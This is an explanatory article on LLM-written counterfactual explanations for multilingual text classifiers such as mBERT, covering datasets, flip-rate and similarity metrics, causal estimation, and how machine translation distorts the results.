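# Counterfactual explanations of multilingual text classifiers: how language models write them and how translation distorts them

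## Counterfactual explanations, multilingual classifiers and the places where translation enters

A counterfactual explanation of a text classifier is an input edited slightly so that the classifier gives it a different label. Comparing the original with the edited version should show which words the label depended on. Large language models can write such edits on request, and researchers have recently tried this in languages other than English, either by writing the edit directly in the target language or by writing it in English and translating it.

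*Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), a study of counterfactuals in six languages, includes a worked example in its instructions to the language models. The example changes the topic of "The athlete set a new record in the marathon" from sports to health. The first step identifies the words that make the sentence about sports: "athlete", "record" and "marathon". The second finds substitutes, with "patient" for "athlete", "showed improvement" for "set a new record", and "rehabilitation" for "marathon". Inserting these into the sentence gives "The patient showed improvement in the rehabilitation."

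This pair implies that the classifier assigned the label "sports" because of the athlete, the record and the marathon, and that it would have assigned "health" with the other words. Anyone with access to the classifier can check this by running it on the new sentence. The researchers don't report doing so for this pair, which they wrote only to show the language models what to do. The pair is also a rather coarse explanation. Only three of the nine original words remain ("the", "in" and "the"), so even if the label did change, we wouldn't know whether replacing "marathon" alone would have been enough.

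### Where the idea came from

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed counterfactual explanations for automated decisions about people. Their standard example is a refused loan, where the applicant is told that they earned £30,000 a year and would have been given the loan if they had earned £45,000. The explanation doesn't describe the model's internals, which may involve millions of variables. They hoped such explanations would help people understand a decision, contest it, and see what they could change to get a better one next time.

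Their definition has a condition that matters for everything later. A counterfactual names some variables, gives other values for them under which the score would have been different, and holds all the remaining variables constant. Ideally it alters as little as possible, which they describe, in a phrase from philosophy, as finding the "closest possible world". (They added that several nearby worlds may be more use than the single closest one, for instance when the smallest change is one the applicant cannot make.)

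It is easy to change only the income on a loan form because the form has separate fields, which text lacks. In *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)*, Ross, Marasović and Peters (2020) adapted counterfactual explanations to text by editing short stretches of a passage until a model's answer changed to a chosen alternative. They treated an explanation as an answer to "why p and not q?", where p is the model's original answer and q is the alternative, so the right edit depends on q. In one of their examples, a model is asked how Ann and her children will travel to Linda's home, and it answers "by train" because the passage mentions meeting them at the train station. Changing the meeting place to "your home on foot" changes the answer to "on foot". Explaining why the answer was not "by car" would need a different edit.

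Ross and her co-authors also wanted the edited text to stay fluent. Otherwise the label might change only because the text was unlike what the classifier normally handles. Machine translation can cause the same problem.

### One classifier for many languages

A text classifier is a program that gives a piece of text one label from a fixed list, such as "spam" or "not spam". Developers usually start with a language model already trained on a large amount of unlabelled text, then train it further on a smaller set of labelled examples (fine-tuning). Those examples often exist only in English. *XNLI* (Conneau, Lample and colleagues, 2018) described two ways to use translation to get around this. In "translate-train", developers translate the labelled examples and train a classifier for each language. In "translate-test", they keep one English classifier and translate every incoming text into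 English.

A multilingual model needs neither. The most important one here is Multilingual BERT, or mBERT, which Google released in 2018. It has 12 layers and 110 million parameters (Ma, Imani and colleagues, 2023, *Taxi1500*), which makes it tiny next to the models that now write counterfactuals for it. Google trained it on Wikipedia text in 104 languages, mainly by hiding words and having the model predict them, and used one vocabulary of word pieces for all the languages.

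*How multilingual is Multilingual BERT?* (Pires, Schlinger and Garrette, 2019) pointed out that little in this design favours transfer between languages. The input has no language marker, and nothing in the training pushes a sentence and its translation towards the same internal representation. Fine-tuning in one language still carries over to others. After training on part-of-speech examples only in Urdu, which uses Arabic script, mBERT tagged Hindi, in Devanagari script, with 91% accuracy. From English to Japanese, accuracy was only 49%. The paper tentatively suggested that pieces common to all languages, such as numbers and web addresses, draw the rest of each vocabulary into a shared space. Newer models have long since surpassed these scores, but the 2026 study with the athlete and the patient still uses mBERT as the classifier to be explained.

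### Three datasets and how their labels travelled

The experiments need the same labelled texts in many languages. In all three datasets, people labelled the English texts, and the versions in other languages use the same labels.

SIB200 is a topic classification dataset with seven topics: science/technology, travel, politics, sports, health, entertainment and geography. *SIB-200* (Adelani, Liu and colleagues, 2023) took 1,004 English sentences from a corpus that professional translators had already translated into some 200 languages, and copied the English labels to the translations in 204 other languages and dialects. The four English-speaking annotators agreed only moderately, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. They split evenly between science and health on a sentence about the heart pumping blood. So the boundary between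 topics that a counterfactual has to cross is already unclear in English.

TAXI1500 is also a topic classification dataset, but its texts are New Testament verses and its six labels are recommendation, faith, description, sin, grace and violence. Ma and colleagues had crowdworkers label 1,077 English verses. Verse numbers are the same in every Bible, so the team could copy each label to the same verse in existing translations in more than 1,500 languages.

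XNLI tests natural language inference. Given a premise and a hypothesis, the classifier predicts whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. In one pair shown in *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages*, the premise describes a boy calling his mother as soon as the school bus drops him off, and the hypothesis is "And he said, Mama, I'm home." The label is neutral because he may have said something else. Professional translators translated 7,500 English pairs into fourteen languages. They translated premises and hypotheses separately so that neither would pick up context from the other, and the translated pairs kept their original labels.

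Conneau and colleagues looked for cases where translation had changed the correct label and found one in Chinese. In English, "upright" followed from "standing", but the Chinese text had "sitting upright", which turned an entailment into a contradiction. They thought such cases were rare. When bilingual annotators relabelled samples, they matched the English consensus label 85% of the time on English text and 83% on French. The small gap suggests that translation into French rarely changed the label, but it is weaker evidence about Swahili or Hindi.

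For SIB200, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned mBERT with every language version of a sentence as a separate training example, all under one label. For XNLI they used a fine-tuned version that was already public. They report these accuracies:

| Language | SIB200 (%) | XNLI (%) |
|---|---|---|
| English | 87.75 | 81.57 |
| German | 86.27 | 71.53 |
| Spanish | 86.76 | 74.73 |
| Hindi | 78.43 | 59.88 |
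| Swahili | 70.10 | 52.25 |
| Arabic | 37.75 | 64.90 |

The Arabic score on SIB200 looks wrong, possibly because the inputs were not Arabic. The study's printed Arabic example contains letters not found in standard Arabic. It appears to be Acehnese, a language of Sumatra, which SIB200 includes in an Arabic-script version. Adelani and colleagues got 48% on that version with XLM-R, a larger multilingual model, against 86.5% to 89.5% on three varieties of Arabic. The mix-up is unconfirmed, and one printed sentence is not enough to establish what the whole file contained. But if the inputs were Acehnese and the language models answered in Arabic, as they did in the printed example, then every "direct" Arabic counterfactual on SIB200 was translated as well as edited.

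### Why English explanations are not enough

Multilingual classifiers make decisions about people who may not read English. Nicholas and Bhatia (2023), in *Lost in Translation*, reported that Meta was using one to detect harmful content in over 100 languages, and that the dating app Bumble was using one to detect unwanted sexual messages. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MACRO*, give fair access for people who do not speak English as one reason to want explanations in other languages. The need is even clearer when people contest a decision, because someone whose Swahili post was removed has to be able to point to the words they actually wrote.

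There is also a technical reason, which would hold even if everyone read English. The classifier labelled the Swahili text, so an English counterfactual tests it on a different input, in a language where its accuracy on XNLI is 82%, compared with 52% in Swahili. The words that drive a label in one language may have no counterpart in the other. For example, Nicholas and Bhatia note that a multilingual model might associate "dove" with peace in every language, although the Basque word, "uso", can be an insult. Editing an English sentence would not reveal this problem. They argued that the odd connections such models make between languages leave their failures hard to identify, diagnose and fix.

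English is still useful, because an engineer responsible for a classifier in thirty languages will not know most of them and will want a translation of the explanation.

### Explaining another model, or explaining oneself

The studies cover two situations that are easy to confuse. In *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages*, the language model that writes the counterfactual (the generator) is separate from the classifier being explained. Three generators (Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma3-27B and Llama3.3-70B, where the last number is the parameter count in billions) write edits to explain mBERT. The prompt contains the text, mBERT's original label and a target label, but no other information from mBERT. The edit is therefore a guess about what would change mBERT's label, and is tested by running mBERT on the edited text.

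In *MACRO*, Wang and colleagues study self-generated counterfactual explanations, in which a model classifies a text, edits it in a way that should change the label, and then classifies the edited text. They test four models of 4 to 12 billion parameters on SIB200 and TAXI1500. A model that fails to flip its own label has failed to predict its own behaviour, whereas Llama may fail to flip mBERT's label because it lacks information about mBERT. Using the same model for both tasks also makes the effect of language skill harder to isolate, because a model with poor Swahili is likely to label and edit the text badly.

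Counterfactuals can serve as training data too. In that case the correct label has to change, whatever any particular classifier makes of the text.

### Where translation can enter

Translation can affect the result at several points between the original English sentence and the explanation that somebody finally reads.

- The dataset. Outside English, the inputs in all three datasets are themselves translations, and their labels come from people who read the English. A label may be off before anyone has edited a word.
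- The route to the counterfactual. For a direct counterfactual, the generator receives the Swahili sentence and edits it in Swahili, though the instructions around it are in English. For a translated counterfactual, it edits the English sentence, and the same model then translates the outcome into Swahili.
- The scoring. Nobody has reference translations for newly written counterfactuals. To judge the quality of a translation, Wang, Nguyen and their co-authors translate it back into English and compare it with the English counterfactual it came from, so errors from both directions end up in one score. They also use back-translation to compare edits made in different languages.
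- The audit. A person who does not know Swahili reads a back-translation, and a mistake in it can hide an edit or create the appearance of one. The same researchers relied on English translations, where they needed them, to sort the generators' errors into types.

Suppose the athlete sentence were a SIB200 item with a Swahili version. On the translated route, mBERT would first label that version, written by a professional translator, and then a machine translation of the English sentence about the patient. If the label changed from sports to health, the cause might be the new topic words. It might also be unintended differences in the rest of the wording, which Wachter's definition would have held constant. To separate the two causes, one can machine-translate the unedited athlete sentence and check whether that alone changes the label.

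## What a counterfactual must satisfy to explain a decision, and what translation adds

A counterfactual explains a decision only if the label changed because of the replaced words and most of the text stayed the same. Researchers can measure whether the label changed, but they use rough proxies for the other conditions. These proxies fail in different ways, and more often outside English.

In the formulas below, M is the classifier being explained, x is an original text and x′ is its counterfactual. M(x) is the label that M gives to x, and N is the number of texts in the experiment.

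### The usual measures

The any-flip rate is the share of counterfactuals that receive a different label from the original:

any-flip rate = (number of texts with M(x′) ≠ M(x)) / N

The comparison is with the classifier's own label for x, whether or not that label was right. The target-flip rate is stricter. The generator receives a label g to aim for, and a counterfactual counts only if it gets there:

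target-flip rate = (number of texts with M(x′) = g) / N

*Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* uses the any-flip rate, under the name "label flip rate". In *MACRO*, Wang and colleagues report both the any-flip and target-flip rates, as the "soft" and "hard" label flipping rates. Since g always differs from M(x), the target-flip rate can't be higher than the any-flip rate, and it can be far lower. When Qwen3-4B edited Swahili sentences from SIB200, about half of its edits changed its own predicted label, but only about one in seven produced the requested topic. Qwen therefore had little control over which label its edits produced. A little over a quarter of the flips reached the target, compared with the sixth expected if the new label were picked at random from the other six topics.

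Both rates count every flip equally, whether the probability of the original label falls from 51% to 49% or from 99% to 1%. They also give full weight to flips that happen because the counterfactual is garbled or in the wrong language.

For minimality, researchers often use the Levenshtein distance, d(x, x′), which is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn x into x′. Dividing it by the length of the original gives

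normalised edit distance = d(x, x′) / |x|

The sentence about the athlete has nine words. Turning it into the sentence about the patient takes four substitutions and two deletions, so the normalised word-level distance is 6/9, or 0.67.

The measure can go above 1 if the counterfactual is longer than the original. In *MACRO*, the German translated counterfactuals from Gemma3-4B averaged 7.64 on SIB200, and the Chinese ones 22.77. Wang and colleagues put such figures down to translation artifacts, but that can hardly be the whole story. An edit distance never exceeds the length of the longer text, so the German outputs must have averaged more than six times the length of the originals. No translation of a lightly edited sentence is that long. The outputs probably contained something else as well, such as comments or several alternative translations. (Qwen3-4B, doing the same job, averaged 0.56.)

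Edit distance also ignores meaning. Inserting "not" adds only one word but can reverse the meaning of a sentence, while a paraphrase that preserves the meaning may change ten words. Wang and colleagues point out that edit distances also can't be compared between languages with different scripts.

Embedding similarity is meant to get around this. A sentence-embedding model turns each text into a vector, v(x), so that texts with similar meanings point in similar directions. The similarity of two texts is the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

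similarity = v(x) · v(x′) / (‖v(x)‖ × ‖v(x′)‖)

A value of 1 means the two vectors point in the same direction, and a value near 0 means the texts are unrelated. The formula printed in *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* has the length of the counterfactual's vector twice in the denominator and omits the length of the original's, so it could give a similarity above 1. The version above is correct and matches the one in *MACRO*.

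The score is reliable only if the embedding model represents the language well. *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* compares the original texts across the six languages. These are translations of one another, so their similarity should be high, but the Swahili versions generally scored lower against the others. A low score for a Swahili counterfactual may thus be partly due to an embedding model that is weak in Swahili. This also casts doubt on the claim in *MACRO* that embeddings make minimality comparable across languages.

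The last measure, perplexity, stands in for fluency. A language model reads the text one word piece at a time, and perplexity summarises how badly it predicts the next piece. For a text of n pieces, w₁ to wₙ:

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) × Σ log p(wₖ | w₁, …, wₖ₋₁) )

A perplexity of 20 means that the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between 20 equally likely pieces. Lower perplexity is better. The formula in *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* is missing its minus sign, which would put every score between 0 and 1. The study's scores are all above 4, so the error seems to be only in the printed formula.

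Low perplexity means that text is predictable, not necessarily good, and its scale varies by language. Among the XNLI originals, English had the highest perplexity of the six languages (104) and Hindi the lowest (67), although the Hindi is a translation of the English. On SIB200, the Hindi originals have a perplexity of 42, while the counterfactuals written directly in Hindi have one between 4 and 5. Light editing can't make professionally translated Hindi ten times more predictable, so either the two calculations differed or the outputs contained something unusual. Perplexity is most useful for comparing texts in one language that the same model scored in the same way.

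### Why a valid counterfactual can still mislead

A flip is good evidence that the whole difference between x and x′ was enough to change the label. An explanation also leads the reader to conclude that the decision depended on the changed words and their meaning. Whether that conclusion is correct is a question of faithfulness. *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals* (Gat, Calderon and colleagues, 2023) describes a faithful explanation as one that accurately reflects the model's underlying reasoning, and notes that the field has no agreed formal definition.

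Counterfactuals can be hard to interpret because many different edits can cross the same boundary. The athlete example makes three replacements, which leaves six partial versions between the original and the full edit. If any one of the replacements would have been enough, there are three shorter counterfactuals, all valid, and each points to a different cause. If only "marathon" mattered, the reader would wrongly conclude that the athlete and the record played a part. Running the classifier on the six partial versions would show which of these is true and takes little compute, but it would not test other substitutes, such as replacing "marathon" with "museum".

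Large edits make it easy to flip the label. Replacing the athlete sentence with a new one about vaccination would almost certainly change the label to "health", but it wouldn't show what in the original led to its label. Language models tend to make such large edits when nothing discourages them. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to prefer counterfactuals with a high score, part of which rewarded small edits. When they left that part out, the any-flip rate on English SIB200 sentences rose from 74% to 93%, and the average similarity to the original fell from 0.66 to 0.35. Flip rate alone would therefore favor the model that makes larger edits.

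An edit can also change the classifier's label without changing the true one. According to *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages*, edits to SIB200 sentences often changed mBERT's label but not the real topic. Such a text carries the wrong label if used as a training example, but it may be the most valuable kind of explanation, because it exposes a cue that the classifier relies on and a careful person would not. A reader may, however, mistake that cue for a sensible reason. If an edit changes the true label but not the classifier's, the counterfactual fails by every measure above, though it still shows that the classifier's output didn't depend on something it should have.

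The true label is easy to lose track of. The XNLI instructions in *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* give the generators a worked example in which the premise is "A woman is talking to a man" and the hypothesis mentions a brown-haired woman and a man with a backpack. The example labels the relation as entailment, but the correct label is neutral because the premise mentions neither hair nor a backpack. (The two sentences may have been swapped.) The example then replaces "man" with "student" to make the relation neutral, although it was already neutral before the edit.

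### Choosing the concept first

Gat and colleagues address most of this. In their method, the experimenter picks a concept in advance, such as the quality of service in a restaurant review, rather than accepting whichever edit flips the label. A language model then rewrites the review so that this concept changes and the others stay the same, and the experimenter measures how much the classifier's output changes. The label doesn't have to flip, and finding no effect is as informative as finding a large one.

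Write f for the classifier's output as a number, for instance the probability of one label. The effect of changing a concept C from c to c′ is

effect = E( f(X) | do(C = c′) ) − E( f(X) | do(C = c) )

where E is an average over texts X. The "do" means that someone sets the concept, as opposed to picking out texts that already have it. This matters because restaurants with rude waiters may also serve worse food. Simply comparing reviews that complain about service with reviews that praise it would give service the credit for some of the effect of the food. For a single review, the estimate of the effect is f(x′) − f(x), and averaging these differences over many reviews estimates the effect in general.

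In one of their examples, "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter" becomes "Excellent lobster and decor, and friendly waiter". Generating such rewrites is slow and expensive, so they also tried matching, which can be up to 1,000 times faster. Matching means searching a collection of real reviews for one that has good service but is otherwise as similar as possible to the original. A match for the lobster review is "A cozy atmosphere with great pizza and service". The two reviews have the same values for the other concepts but little else in common. The researchers trained an embedding model specifically to find closer matches.

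They judge explanations by order-faithfulness: if a method ranks one concept's influence above another's, the first concept's true effect must also be larger. They prove that methods based on approximate counterfactuals meet this criterion on average. Methods that use only existing texts and predictions can fail it, because one can always construct a case in which a hidden common cause reverses the true order without changing the observed data.

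They tested this on CEBaB, a benchmark of restaurant reviews that people had rewritten to change one concept at a time. The error is the distance between a method's estimated effects and those computed from the human rewrites, averaged over five sentiment models. ChatGPT, given only instructions, had an error of 0.32, compared with 0.52 for their best matching method and 0.66 for random matching. Averaging over ten counterfactuals or matches per review reduced these errors to 0.29, 0.46 and 0.54. However, the human rewrites are themselves approximations. *LIBERTy* (2026) calls the benchmark limited for testing today's language models and replaces it with texts generated from a fully specified causal model, so the reference effects follow from how the texts were made.

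The approach requires a causal graph, a diagram of which concepts influence which, and it must be possible in principle to work out the effect from that graph. The rewrite must hold fixed any concept that influences both the chosen concept and the outcome. Whether it also holds fixed the concepts that lie between those two depends on which effect the experimenter wants to measure. Gat and colleagues discuss a patient's message about a cough, a sore throat and a loss of taste, where the cough may have caused the sore throat. To measure the direct effect of the cough on a diagnosis, the rewrite makes the cough milder and leaves the sore throat unchanged, whereas for the total effect it lets the sore throat improve too.

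The condition that matters most for translation is in their definition of an approximate counterfactual. Its output must equal the output for the perfect counterfactual plus an error ε, and that error must average zero:

f(x′) = f(perfect counterfactual) + ε, with E(ε) = 0

The proof that these methods are order-faithful follows almost directly from this definition. The guarantee therefore depends on the assumption, which a rewriter can violate by consistently making some other change, such as correcting the grammar. Someone whose post was removed also wants to know about that post, and the average influence of a concept over thousands of posts may not explain it.

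### Two changes in one comparison

A machine translator is one such rewriter. Let x now be the Swahili original, e its English parallel, e′ the edited English and T the translator. The translated counterfactual is T(e′), and the reported flip is determined by comparing M(T(e′)) with M(x).

As with the athlete sentence, this comparison mixes the edit with the switch from a professional's wording to a machine's. Putting T(e), the machine translation of the unedited English, between the two ends separates the changes. For a numerical output f:

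f(T(e′)) − f(x) = ( f(T(e′)) − f(T(e)) ) + ( f(T(e)) − f(x) )

The equation always holds because f(T(e)) is added once and subtracted once. The first bracket on the right is the effect of the edit itself, measured between two texts produced by the same translator. The second is the effect of replacing the original wording with a machine translation. Measuring this second effect requires translating the unedited English and running the classifier on the result. This translation-only control adds one translation and one classifier run per input.

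The English label M(e) is unsuitable as a baseline because comparing against it also introduces a change of language. mBERT's accuracy on XNLI is 29 points higher in English than in Swahili. If both scores come from the same parallel items, mBERT must label the two versions differently for at least 29% of them, even without an edit or machine translation.

Minimality needs the same correction. Comparing T(e′) with x counts every difference in the translator's style as part of the edit. Comparing T(e′) with T(e) is fairer. It would still penalise a generator for rewriting half the sentence, but not for the translator's use of a different word for "improvement".

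Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, solved a closely related problem in English. They studied reward models, which score a chatbot's answers and which developers use in training it. One way to measure how much positive sentiment, for example, affects the score is to ask GPT-4o to rewrite a negative answer as a positive one and compare the scores. But GPT-4o nearly always corrects typos too, so the difference includes a reward for better spelling. The researchers therefore had GPT-4o turn the positive rewrite negative again, and compared the two rewrites. Both have clean spelling, so typos no longer affect the comparison. Comparing T(e′) with T(e) works on the same principle, because both have been through the translator.

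Reber and colleagues prove that their estimates are correct on average under two assumptions. First, the rewriter's unrequested changes must not depend on the direction of the rewrite, so GPT-4o must be as likely to fix typos when making an answer positive as when making it negative. Second, those changes must add a separate amount to the score, without interacting with the attribute under study. They note that these assumptions are sufficient, but that others might also work. For translation, the first assumption means that the translator should treat e and e′ alike. The second can hold at least roughly for probabilities, but it is a problem for label counts because a label changes all at once when a score crosses a threshold.

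### Why subtraction gives only a bound

Suppose that, for 100 Swahili inputs, 90 translated counterfactuals get a different label from the original, and 30 of the 100 unedited translations in the translation-only control do too. Subtracting these counts doesn't establish that the edit was responsible for 60 flips and translation for 30.

What follows from the two totals is weaker. Translation alone changed the label of 30 inputs, so at most 30 of the 90 flips can fall on those. At least 60 must therefore fall on inputs whose label survived translation. There could be more than 60, up to all 70 such inputs:

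| Invented example | T(e) has the same label as x | T(e) has a different label from x | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| T(e′) has a different label from x | 60 to 70 | 20 to 30 | 90 |
| T(e′) has the same label as x | 0 to 10 | 0 to 10 | 10 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

In the top left cell, translation alone left the label unchanged and the generator's edit then changed it, so those flips are due to the edit. The 20 to 30 inputs in the cell beside it are ambiguous. If the original was classified as "sports" and both the unedited and edited translations as "travel", the edit did not change the label, and the reported flip is due entirely to translation. If the unedited translation was classified as "travel" and the edited one as "health", the edit did change the label, but translation had already altered it.

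The bottom row can also include inputs where the edit changed the label. If translation changed a sentence's label from "sports" to "travel" and the edit changed it back, the reported comparison shows no flip. In total, the edit may have changed the label on anywhere from 60 to all 100 inputs. With only two possible labels, the range narrows to between 60 and 80, because two texts whose labels both differ from the original's must then have the same label.

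So 60 is a lower bound, and the totals don't determine the exact number. Whoever ran the control can find it without another experiment by comparing the three labels they already have for each input, M(x), M(T(e)) and M(T(e′)).

Even the 60 certain cases show only that the edit changed the label of the translated sentence, which is not the sentence the classifier originally judged. Translation may have moved the text close to the decision boundary without crossing it, so that a small edit was enough to change the label. The same edit might have failed in the original Swahili. Where M(T(e)) differs from M(x), a counterfactual for T(e) explains a different decision from the one on x. To explain the decision on x, it is reasonable to require at least that the unedited translation keeps the original label and the edited one loses it.

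The comparison also assumes that T(e) and T(e′) differ only where the edit requires it. A language model may phrase the rest of the sentence differently in the second translation, either because the new word affects the grammar around it or because the model's output is partly random. Translating e twice and comparing the labels would show how much of the apparent effect comes from this randomness.

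Direct counterfactuals don't pass through a translator, but the generator can still reword parts of a Swahili sentence that didn't need to change. The equivalent control would be to ask the generator for a rewrite that keeps the topic.

### Random and systematic translation errors

The damage from translation depends on whether its errors follow a pattern. *VoirDire* (2026), a paper on language models as judges of other models' output, divides the difference between a text and its rewrite into the intended change, accidental changes to the thing under evaluation, other unintended changes, and noise in the judge. It argues that checks on the rewrites don't have to remove every error, as long as the unwanted parts stay small relative to the intended change. Translation can introduce both kinds of unwanted change. A different synonym usually preserves the meaning, while a lost "not" can change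 the correct label.

Suppose first that the translator's choices raise the classifier's score in some sentences and lower it in others, with no overall tendency. Over many inputs, these changes largely cancel, so the average of f(T(e′)) − f(x) stays close to the true value. Gat and colleagues assume this case. Averaging over several translations of the same sentence helps for the same reason.

Random translation errors can cancel out in an average of score changes, but not in a count of flips, because every flip adds to the count. If 20 sentences are so close to a boundary that any rewording has an even chance of changing their label, the changes in score may average zero, yet about 10 labels will differ from the original. Purely random translation error can therefore raise the any-flip rate, and testing more sentences measures the inflated rate more precisely without lowering it.

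Systematic errors change texts in the same way each time, and some do little harm to the comparison between T(e′) and T(e). If the translator always chooses a formal register, both texts are formal, and the influence of register mostly cancels out, as that of the typos did for Reber and colleagues.

A lost negation is worse when the negation is the edit. Suppose the English original is "The committee approved the plan", and the generator changes it to "The committee did not approve the plan". If the translator drops the "not", T(e′) may be identical to T(e). The classifier then gives both the same label, and the experiment records that negation has no effect, even though the classifier never received a negated sentence. The translation-only control can't detect this, because the unedited sentence had no negation to lose. Repeating the translation ten times doesn't help if the "not" disappears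 every time. Because the error depends on which of the two sentences is being translated, it also breaks the first assumption of Reber and colleagues.

If the negation is in the original sentence and the edit concerns something else, the translator may drop the negation from both T(e) and T(e′). The two translations are then fairly matched, but they state the opposite of x. If the classifier responds to negation, the control can help, because M(T(e)) will tend to differ from M(x). In topic classification the two labels usually won't differ, because a sentence about a committee is about politics whether or not the plan went through. In natural language inference, however, the same missing word can turn an entailment into a contradiction. To catch the cases that the control misses, someone who can read the edited translation has to check that the edit is still there.

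## Experiments in English: how language models write counterfactuals and how flips are checked

Even in English, where no translation is involved, language models often fail to flip a label, or flip it only by rewriting too much of the text. Researchers later applied the prompts and checks developed in the English experiments to other languages.

### From trained editors to prompts

The early methods trained a special editor. In MiCE, Ross and colleagues chose which words to blank out using the classifier's gradients, which measure how strongly its output reacts to a small change in each word. A second language model, T5, fine-tuned on labelled texts from the same task, then filled the gaps with words to suit a target label. According to the survey *Interpretation of Black Box NLP Models* (2022), MiCE uses binary search to find how much text to blank out and keeps the candidates that change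 the classifier's answer with the highest confidence.

Polyjuice (2021) writes counterfactuals without using the classifier. Its developers fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model, on existing collections of counterfactuals. The user picks a type of change, such as negation or deletion, and can put a blank where the change should go. *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing* (2022) found that some outputs still contained placeholder words. The classifier is used only afterwards, when the user keeps the edits that change its prediction most. For this reason, another survey, *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), was unsure whether Polyjuice really explains a model. *TIGTEC* (2023) objected on practical grounds that many tasks have no counterfactuals to train such an editor on.

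Prompting made the trained editor unnecessary. In *LLMs for Generating and Evaluating Counterfactuals*, Nguyen, Youssef and colleagues (2024) prompted general-purpose language models to follow the three steps used on the athlete sentence: find all the words that contribute to flipping the label, find replacements that lead to the target label, and put them into the text. Each prompt demonstrated these steps on a human-written counterfactual chosen for its similarity to the new text. Unlike in MiCE, the generator gets no information about which words the classifier relies on.

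*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how the first step affects an edit. When asked directly for a positive version of "The movie was dull, predictable, and failed to engage the audience," the model writes "The movie was engaging, enjoyable, and pleasantly surprising." In the stepwise version, the model first lists "dull", "predictable", "failed" and "engage", and may then change only words on that list. It writes "The movie was engaging, enjoyable, and managed to engage the audience." This is clumsier, but it replaces only three of the eleven words, while the direct version takes seven word edits.

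Nguyen and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and open models from the Llama 2 and Mistral families on film reviews, natural language inference and hate speech. They used BERT-type classifiers to measure the target-flip rates of the models and of crowdworkers. On film reviews, GPT-4 reached 94% and crowdworkers 86%, but GPT-4 changed about twice as much of the text as they did. Llama 2 70B reached 93% with a normalised edit distance of 1.37, so it was mostly writing new reviews. Natural language inference was harder. When only the hypothesis could be edited, crowdworkers flipped 80% of the labels, GPT-4 66% and the other models between 32% and 47%.

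When the edit had to go into the premise, even the crowdworkers' edits flipped the classifier's prediction only 59% of the time. The crowdworkers wrote these edits to change the correct label, without targeting a particular classifier, so many of the misses are probably the classifier's mistakes. GPT-4's 57% on the same task therefore understates the quality of its edits.

### Telling the generator which words matter

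A generator that lists the important words itself can get them wrong. *FitCF* (Wang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2025) examined FIZLE, an earlier method that works this way, and found that 64.5% of the lists Llama3-8B produced for news articles included words that were not in the article.

Their first method, ZeroCF, takes the words from a classifier instead. A BERT model fine-tuned for the task labels the text, and an attribution method scores how much each word contributed to that label. The prompt then gives the generator the highest-scoring words. They tried four attribution methods, including SHAP, which estimates each word's average contribution across many combinations of words.

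The second method, FitCF, adds worked examples without asking anyone to write them. It sorts the dataset into clusters of similar texts, picks some from the middle of each cluster, and has ZeroCF write their counterfactuals. BERT labels the originals and the edits, and the pairs with different labels go into the prompt as examples. For news articles with four possible topics (the AG News dataset), the any-flip rates with SHAP were:

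| Generator | FIZLE (%) | ZeroCF (%) | FitCF (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 93.5 | 98.0 | 94.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 49.0 | 55.5 | 62.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 21.5 | 25.0 | 39.0 |

The researchers write that FitCF consistently beats ZeroCF, but the first row is one of several exceptions. There was less room for improvement on short film reviews, because all but one combination of model and method already reached at least 85%.

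The important words also seem to matter less than the examples. With Qwen2.5-72B and SHAP, leaving out the words lowered the flip rate on news from 39% to 37%, while halving the number of examples lowered it to 14%. With plain gradients as the attribution method, the words had a much larger effect, raising the flip rate from 41.5% to 77%, but the edits became nearly three times as large.

It is unclear which model these counterfactuals explain, because BERT chooses the words and checks the examples, but the final flip rate is based on the generator's labels for its own output. A word that BERT relies on may not matter to Llama. Wang and colleagues suggest that the largest model flips least because it is better at recognising what a text is still about after the edit. If so, the 8-billion-parameter model scores high partly because it is worse at recognising this.

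### Trying again until the label changes

*Iterative Feedback-driven Counterfactual Example Refinement* (Wang, Wang and Feldhus, 2026) presents iFlip, a method that uses one classifier throughout. The generator writes a counterfactual, and BERT, the classifier being explained, labels it. If BERT assigns the target label, the process stops. Otherwise the generator gets the failed attempt back with feedback and revises it, up to a fixed number of rounds.

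They tried three kinds of feedback. One is BERT's confidence in its current label, another is a list of the words that contributed most to it, and the third is a written critique of the edit by the generator itself. With Llama3.3-70B as generator, a single direct prompt and iFlip with all three kinds of feedback compared as follows:

| Task | One prompt: any-flip rate (%) | One prompt: similarity | iFlip: any-flip rate (%) | iFlip: similarity |
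|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 92.4 | 0.87 | 100 | 0.90 |
| News topics | 41.6 | 0.71 | 97.5 | 0.46 |
| Inference, editing the premise | 40.2 | 0.90 | 59.2 | 0.86 |
| Inference, editing the hypothesis | 53.4 | 0.93 | 60.2 | 0.93 |

Wang and colleagues report an average relative gain of 79% in flips, with a 5% loss in similarity, across all their settings and baselines. Both the gain and the loss were largest for news articles, where a similarity of 0.46 suggests that many were rewritten into different articles.

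The feedback itself explains only a small part of the gain. With the smallest generator, OLMo2-7B, the average flip rate over the four tasks was 40% for a single prompt and 75% when the model could retry without any feedback. Lists of important words gave between 75% and 79%, depending on the attribution method, but lists of randomly chosen words gave 80%. Only BERT's confidence did slightly better, at 81%. Most of the improvement thus came from trying repeatedly and stopping at the first success. (Stopping matters, because later revisions sometimes undid a flip.)

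Retrying makes validity easy to guarantee, since BERT did change its label on the final text. But each new attempt also gives an incidental rewording another chance to flip the label. Wang and colleagues noticed that the generators often ignored the listed words and rephrased whole sentences. Three people rated ten of the news examples and gave iFlip 5.1 out of 6 for overall satisfaction, compared with 2.9 for the single prompt. The sample is small, and the ratings measure how convincing the explanations seemed, not whether they identified the right words.

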